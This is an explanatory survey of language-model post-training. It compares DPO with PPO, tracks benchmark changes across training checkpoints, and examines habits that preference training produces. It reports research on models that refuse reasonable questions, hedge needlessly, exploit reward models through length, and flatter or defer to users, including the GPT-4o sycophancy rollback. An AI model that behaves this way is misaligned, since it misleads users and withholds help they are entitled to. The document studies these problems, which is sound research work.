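Generating fresh responses takes the most resources when a task has many steps. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO instead of the more resource-intensive online reinforcement learning to train a research agent, a model that searches for information over many steps. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst, which produced at most four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The pairs stayed the same throughout training, but they showed mistakes the model itself was making when training began.

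### PPO against DPO

The first results favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the researchers had no strong PPO model to compare with, because the ready-made one they tried was no better than its base model.

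*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) challenged this with a counterexample in which there are three possible responses and the reference model never writes the third. If the data contains only a preference for the first over the second, DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite. PPO applies the penalty to responses that the policy writes, whereas DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset.

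*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful early comparison of the two methods. Both methods started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same preference data, which for PPO went into training the reward model. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
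| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human comparisons) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their working on reasoning problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

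The choice of data made a much bigger difference. With either method, the best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points. Chatbot Arena data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, apparently because its volunteer raters often preferred more toxic answers. The quality of the data mattered more than its size. HelpSteer's labellers rated several aspects of each response separately, and DPO did about as well with its 9,270 examples as with the 158,530 in HH-RLHF.

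PPO's small lead may come from training on the model's own new responses rather than from its update rule. DPO learned from a fixed dataset, and Ivison and colleagues didn't test it with new responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the opposite test, using a simplified PPO on fixed data with rewards of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. It matched DPO on every model except the largest (30 billion parameters), where it did worse. This suggests that PPO's update rule has no advantage on fixed data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three papers suggesting that online training often gives better results, though it argues that offline methods are still worth developing.

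A separate reward model has some advantages too, since it can score responses to prompts that have no comparisons, and it can be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's score on school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO avoids the noise of estimating rewards from single samples, but doesn't guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. DPO's derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tested a toy policy with three responses and one adjustable number. DPO made the best response the most likely, at 0.48, when all pairs were equally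 common, but the least likely, at 0.21, when one pair was ten times as common as the others. Real models have billions of weights, so it's unclear how often this matters, but it is a reason to check how often each kind of comparison appears in a dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) says that side-by-side studies of the quality of open DPO datasets were still lacking.

Zephyr, the Tulu models and *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO, while DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with GRPO. Developers of the leading closed models haven't published full recipes, so outsiders can't tell how much each model relies on DPO.

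## What changes in the outputs after each stage?

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. Giving every checkpoint the same prompts shows how each stage changed the outputs.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 on its own, GPT-3 with worked examples added to its prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO. To find good examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and they chose the text that led to the highest reward model scores. Labellers judged the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

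Labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, SFT and PPO. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71%, so a good prompt closed part of the gap. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as SFT.

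Most of the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, who tended to write plain instructions. That put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the ball's weight and the distance, and then said the pumpkin might fall, crack or be obliterated. InstructGPT's answer is better, but it hedges even though the result is fairly obvious. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their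 instructions to labellers to reward humility about the limits of one's knowledge. They chose the prompt to illustrate this fault but did not select the outputs.

### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

The InstructGPT paper reports that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time, and InstructGPT 21%, on tasks that should use only information from the supplied text, such as summarising an article. A table on OpenAI's web page adds the SFT model and gives a somewhat lower figure for InstructGPT. All scores run from 0 to 1.

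| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

SFT accounts for the whole fall in made-up information, and reinforcement learning then undid some of it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, SFT made no real difference, but reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score. RLHF therefore did not simply make the model more truthful. The SFT model may have invented less because its answers said less. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the SFT model's output was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and thought it might be writing very short or broken responses.

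In that test, the models completed sentences whose openings were often rude. When the prompt also included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt called for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Training had made the model more responsive to instructions, including harmful ones.

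The researchers measured bias by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ in a detail such as gender. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between them, which gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 gives 0.88 bits. InstructGPT was no closer to an even split than GPT-3, and it was further from one when told to be respectful. A weakness of this measure is that it counts any strong preference as bias, including a preference for the less stereotyped sentence. The researchers concluded only that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs.

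### Scores from two open recipes

InstructGPT's training data is private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data, checkpoints and scores for two more recent model families. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. It used SFT on about 940,000 prompts, then DPO on response pairs that language models had judged, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks test whether answers are correct and instructions were followed.

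Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages on their own base models in *Olmo 3*. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace first. The last training stage combines verifiable rewards with a language model's ratings of ordinary chat.

Each cell below gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Test settings differ between model families, so changes within a cell are more informative than differences between columns.

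| Type of benchmark | Tülu 3, 70B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 |
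| Safety (average of several tests) | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |

DPO has its largest effect on chat. It nearly doubled Tülu 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Lambert says this stage substantially boosts the model's "chattiness". The final stage left Tülu 3's chat score unchanged and lowered the scores of both Olmo models by about 10 points each.

Precise instruction following depends more on reinforcement learning. IFEval uses a program to check requirements such as a set number of paragraphs. The training rewards use some of the same kinds of requirement, so part of any gain on IFEval comes from training on similar tasks. IFBench is a fairer check because Ettinger and colleagues kept it out of development. On IFBench, the Think model scored 37.0 after SFT, 34.4 after DPO and 68.1 after reinforcement learning. The Instruct model gained more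 from DPO (29.7 to 36.3) than from the last stage (36.3 to 39.7).

Which stage raises mathematics scores more depends on how hard the problems are. For the Instruct model, DPO raised the MATH score more than reinforcement learning did. On AIME 2025, which is much harder, DPO raised the model's score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. DPO doesn't always help. In the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, it lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9 before RLVR raised it to 67.3.

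Scores on knowledge benchmarks change least. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so better reasoning could explain some of the gains. PopQA questions need only short factual answers, so reasoning has less effect on the score. Tülu 3's PopQA score fell slightly after SFT, from 48.6 to 46.5. The Olmo Instruct model's score rose from 23.7 to 28.5 with DPO and then fell to 25.0.

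Some of the small changes in the table are probably noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and about 0.2 on MMLU. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single score, so Tülu 3's half-point changes on IFEval could easily be noise. Two tables in *Olmo 3* give different IFEval scores, 80.6 and 82.3, for what appears to be the same Think checkpoint.

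The size of an effect also depends on how long a stage lasts. Olmo 3 Think had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3.1 Think continued the same run to 2,300. The extra steps raised the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 and the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1.

### Is it the method or the data?

Each stage has its own prompts, responses and loss, so the scores can't show whether the data or the loss caused a change. For example, Tülu 3 introduced tens of thousands of new prompts with precise requirements at the DPO stage, after SFT. The scores also don't show how much SFT contributed, because they don't include either family's base model.

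Ettinger and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. They started with an early 7-billion-parameter Think model. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote responses to a new set of prompts, and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the responses to reject. The table shows scores on some of the benchmarks and the average over ten.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | IFEval |
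|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before the experiment | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the strong model's responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, strong model's responses over weak model's | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the SFT model on the strong model's responses as demonstrations made it worse on all ten benchmarks, but using them as the preferred responses in DPO pairs made it better on average. Ettinger and colleagues think the SFT model had already learned from better examples, so it had nothing left to gain by imitating these responses but could still learn from how they differed from bad ones. DPO also used the rejected responses as extra data, but those came from a model that averaged 35.1 and were too poor to use as demonstrations.

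DPO also enabled the model to solve problems that the SFT model was unlikely to solve at all. A model can raise its average score just by more often solving problems that it could already solve occasionally. To check whether this fully explained the gains from DPO, the researchers let each model try every AIME problem up to 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The DPO model solved more problems than the SFT model even with many attempts, so greater consistency did not account for all of the gains.

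Another experiment applied reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it. The average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after adding DPO alone, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 after adding DPO and then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score to between 82 and 83 whether or not DPO came first, which supports the view that the last stage, reinforcement learning, is responsible for the skill IFEval measures. Each figure comes from a single run.

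The outputs also depend on what the reward covers. When the researchers rewarded a model only for obeying IFEval-style requirements, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in the other kinds of task, including chat rated by a language model, largely prevented the drop.

Some behavior hardly changes after SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how language models choose between risky options and fitted the same mathematical model of choice to Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. It found no systematic change due to DPO or reinforcement learning. The Instruct and Think versions did differ, and the paper suggests SFT may be the main source of the difference.

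### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The safety row in the table shows a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that goes back to the first assistants trained with RLHF. Refusing a request is usually harmless but almost never helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that, for Anthropic's early models, workers compared responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness in separate tasks. For harmlessness, they also tried to provoke the model into harmful responses (red teaming). Anthropic trained some policies on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both sets. The policies trained on both were significantly more harmless.

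Combining the two sets is difficult because they reward different behavior on prompts that can look alike. For example, most people who ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, so the helpful response is to tell them. But if many of the red-teaming prompts are about poisons and workers preferred the refusals, the reward model may score a refusal higher here too, which trains the policy to refuse a reasonable question. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists these competing objectives among its subjects, and many of the policies from earlier in that project gave the same cautious reply to anything sensitive.

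OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data, and Ouyang and colleagues let the model produce harmful or dishonest text when a user asked for it. They call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. They were considering training it to refuse, but worried that it would also refuse innocent requests. They also noted that the right amount of refusal depends on the product, since toxic text is useful to someone training a toxicity filter, and suggested making refusals adjustable when the model is in use.

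Developers now train refusals mostly with ordinary post-training data. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected about 111,000 prompts that a model should decline or handle with care, including disguised attempts to get harmful answers. These made up about 12% of the SFT prompts, and safety prompts were about 15% of those available for DPO. Tülu 3's safety score still fell during DPO at all three model sizes, by 2.2 to 5.9 points, so a shortage of safety prompts probably didn't cause the drop. The preference for fuller, more helpful answers on other prompts may have carried over to the safety prompts, but the scores aren't enough to confirm that.

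Olmo 3 Think shows how much the demonstrations matter. Its safety score after SFT was only 64.8, compared with 92.1 for Olmo 3.1 Instruct. Safety prompts made up about 4% of Think's SFT data, and DeepSeek's R1 generated the responses. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses scored 63.6 on the same tests, so Think may have learned its safety behavior from R1's responses. Think's score later rose to 83.6, which is harder to explain because the reinforcement learning data had no safety category.

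Another approach is Anthropic's use of demonstrations that explain the reasons for good behavior. A model that has learned these reasons might be better at distinguishing the question about cleaners from a request for a weapon.

### What the judges can miss

InstructGPT's win rates are based mainly on the judgments of people who had also supplied its training data. Labellers who had no part in the training preferred it to GPT-3 about as often, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few individuals. But these labellers came from the same contracting firms and, like the first group, had to guess what customers wanted.

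AlpacaEval has a similar problem, although its judge is a language model. Language models also chose the preferred responses in Tülu 3's DPO data. If these models prefer the same style, DPO will train Tülu 3 toward that style and raise its AlpacaEval score, whether or not people like the style. The gains on MATH and IFEval are more convincing evidence of ability because MATH has known answers and IFEval uses programmed checks. Model judges don't all agree, though. For example, Olmo 3 Think's AlpacaEval score fell during reinforcement learning even though another language model was rewarding good chat responses.

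Developers also choose their data and settings by looking at benchmark scores, which tends to inflate those scores. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of benchmarks, none of them for safety, and didn't look at the results until they had finished development.

A win rate also counts a slight improvement the same as a large one, and it averages over all the tasks in the prompt set. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and 3.5% asked for classification. With that mix, a model that won every comparison on the open-ended prompts and half in every other category would have an overall win rate of 78.5%. If it lost every classification comparison instead of half of them, its win rate would fall by less than 2 points.

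## What unwanted habits does training on preferences produce?

Preference training reinforces any trait that tends to accompany preferred answers, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If labellers slightly favor long, agreeable or cautious answers, a reward model can learn that preference, and optimisation can then make it a habit in the language model.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences: human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). They then sorted responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length ranges and checked how much the reward rose within each range.

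| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because the SFT answers there were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

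For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with a real reward model. The judges were language models, which may favor long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses on WebGPT gave longer answers than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty explains the difference. The penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to add length by being more descriptive.

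The problem came from the reward models. Their scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, even though the longer response was preferred only slightly more often than not.

None of the remedies worked in every setting. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rescaling the rewards shortened them to 128 tokens with a 49% win rate, but the win rate on RLCD was only 41%. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The best change to the reward model's training cut the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 without losing accuracy.

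Length bias is easier to correct in evaluation. On AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

p(model preferred) = σ( model effect + length effect + instruction effect )

The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off for large differences. Setting this term to zero gives the corrected win rate. For example, if the length effect is 0.76 and the other two terms are zero, meaning the models are equally good, the raw win rate is 68% and the corrected one is 50%.

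The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which suggests that length had raised their scores. But the correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also remove credit that a longer answer deserved.

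### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

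To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each response was. A simple statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

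Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts and the plain correction gave no reasons. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, and a user who held the misconception might like the correction less.

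Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Both were already present when reinforcement learning began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim with probability p. Under the best policy, that probability changes by

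p × (1 − p) × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses − average over correcting responses) / Z

Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake scores 1, correcting it scores 0 and β is 1. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 40% of the time. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the best policy agrees 2.7% of the time. A biased reward therefore adds fewer errors when the reference model already corrects the mistake almost every time.

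The average is over exponentials of the scores, so a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 one time in ten. Corrections have the higher average score, but training makes agreement rarer only at β = 2. At β = 1 it makes agreement more common, because the rare, well-written flattery that scores 3 raises the exponential average for agreement above that for corrections.

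Both papers propose changing the reward. Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy somewhat by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the preference model reads. In principle, a better preference model could reduce it much more. For the hardest misconceptions, they generated 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic, and the Claude 2 preference model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge would have had to do so only about 25% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. The penalty applies to prompts that contain a false belief, so a developer needs some way to identify those prompts.

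### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began a full rollback on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger because they can favor agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change.

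Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it. The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was open to much the same bias as the new reward.

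OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with the numbers.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have disagreed about whether preference training creates sycophancy or only strengthens it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviors. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions, directly measuring the probability each checkpoint assigned to each option.

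The first behavior is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training changed the size of these effects but rarely changed how they ranked. The behavior therefore comes mainly from pretraining.

Released models often change their answers less than base models do in this test, which can make them look less sycophantic. Yao and colleagues show that they are mostly just more certain of their answers. For example, if a base model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, the gap between their scores is 0.69. A user's claim that adds 1 to the wrong option's score therefore changes the answer. If post-training has moved the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.02, the gap is 3.87, and the same claim doesn't change the answer. The extra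 certainty also makes the model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user corrects it.

The second behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model. Released models gave up more than half of their lowest-confidence correct answers and 6% to 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a different answer, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. Most switched nearly as often when their confidence had been high, although Qwen2.5 Instruct usually kept its highest-confidence answers.

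This second behavior was already present after SFT, so preference training isn't its only cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced how often it did so. In OLMo 2, the tendency to give in increased at every stage. The demonstrations may include many polite apologies to users, but Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of a recipe is responsible. The models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first.

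There is also little evidence on how users experience these habits. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that the research does not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

### Less varied answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how SFT and RLHF affect performance on unfamiliar prompts and the variety of outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models on new kinds of request, including instructions with several steps.

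RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Its advantage was larger on the multi-step instructions, which differed most from the training data. On news articles, though, performance dropped by about the same amount for both methods.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. They counted distinct words and phrases, compared the summaries' meanings using a separate language model, and checked how often sentences contradicted one another. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but contradicted one another just as often. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same kind of reward model didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect.

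Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty reduced the variety of outputs, even though it keeps the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are more varied. Performance also fell, as expected. They found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures work poorly on long answers.

Strong optimisation for any reward narrows a model's output, and labellers' tastes can narrow it further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that people tend to favour responses that a base model considers more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is called typicality bias. A reward model that learns people's preferences perfectly will also learn this bias, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it.

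The formula for the best policy shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reward is a response's quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. For responses of equal quality, the best policy is then proportional to

reference(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.02, the exponent is 5. If the reference model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. This is the same as choosing among the jokes at a temperature of 0.2.

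Post-training data can also contain clichés. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work that traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

If different developers' models learn similar preferences from similar data, their answers may converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that this has happened, based on comparing answers to real users' open-ended requests within and between models. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that those responses don't fall into two clusters. They also criticize the original paper for measuring similarity against responses to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to the same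 question will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

### Factual and creative prompts

A model should vary its poems but give the same answer every time it is asked for the capital of France. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes a test in which researchers sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts, at a range of temperatures. As RLHF went on, the model increasingly gave the same response to a factual prompt, even at a high temperature. Responses to creative prompts kept more of their variety, so RLHF had in effect lowered the temperature more for factual prompts.

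*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA tests factual knowledge, so this agreement is a problem only if the repeated answer is wrong or the model should have been unsure.

The loss is clearest when a task calls for unpredictability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some sets of options, the top option's score was more than 14 above the next one's, which makes the top option over a million times as likely as the next. At a temperature of 2, it is still about 1,100 times as likely.

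Peter West and Christopher Potts reported in 2025 that base models beat aligned ones at producing random numbers and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Aligned models picked the number 7 disproportionately often. In creative writing, their text tended to be pleasant but less original. A base model may therefore be the better choice for generating many different ideas, if someone filters out the bad ones.

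Several remedies for lost variety keep the aligned model. Verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random using those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured variety, contrary to the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that fixing the problem requires changes to training.

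Other methods change the training itself. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty, which raised a measure of variety by 16.7% over ordinary RLHF for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 6.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a method that keeps rare but good responses when choosing preference data, and another that gives unusual answers more weight in the loss. SFT on varied examples is another option. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out too varied and others not varied enough, and that SFT can move either kind towards the variety of the target data.

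### Hedging

InstructGPT's evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin was part of a wider habit. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes said a simple question had no single answer even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected that the reward model had learned a general preference for hedging from their instruction to reward humility.

A sensible instruction to labellers could make a model hedge too much, as a made-up example shows. Suppose labellers' judgements amount to 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a hedge. The model should then answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and otherwise hedge. But if the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 70% of the definite answers in its training data were right, it will score every definite answer at about 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, compared with 0 for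 a hedge. The policy then learns to hedge even on questions it would answer correctly.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other habits. Ouyang and colleagues offered it as a guess and did not report any training run with different labelling instructions. SFT may also contribute, since Lin and colleagues saw a similar shift towards words such as "However" in models whose only fine-tuning was SFT.

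Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection could greatly reduce needless hedging. Labellers would look for prompts on which the model hedges unnecessarily, and the resulting comparisons would train the reward model to score direct answers higher when they are better. Simply telling labellers to prefer confident answers would risk making the model overconfident, because a reward model that can't check facts would then give high scores to confident mistakes.

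### Siding with the grader

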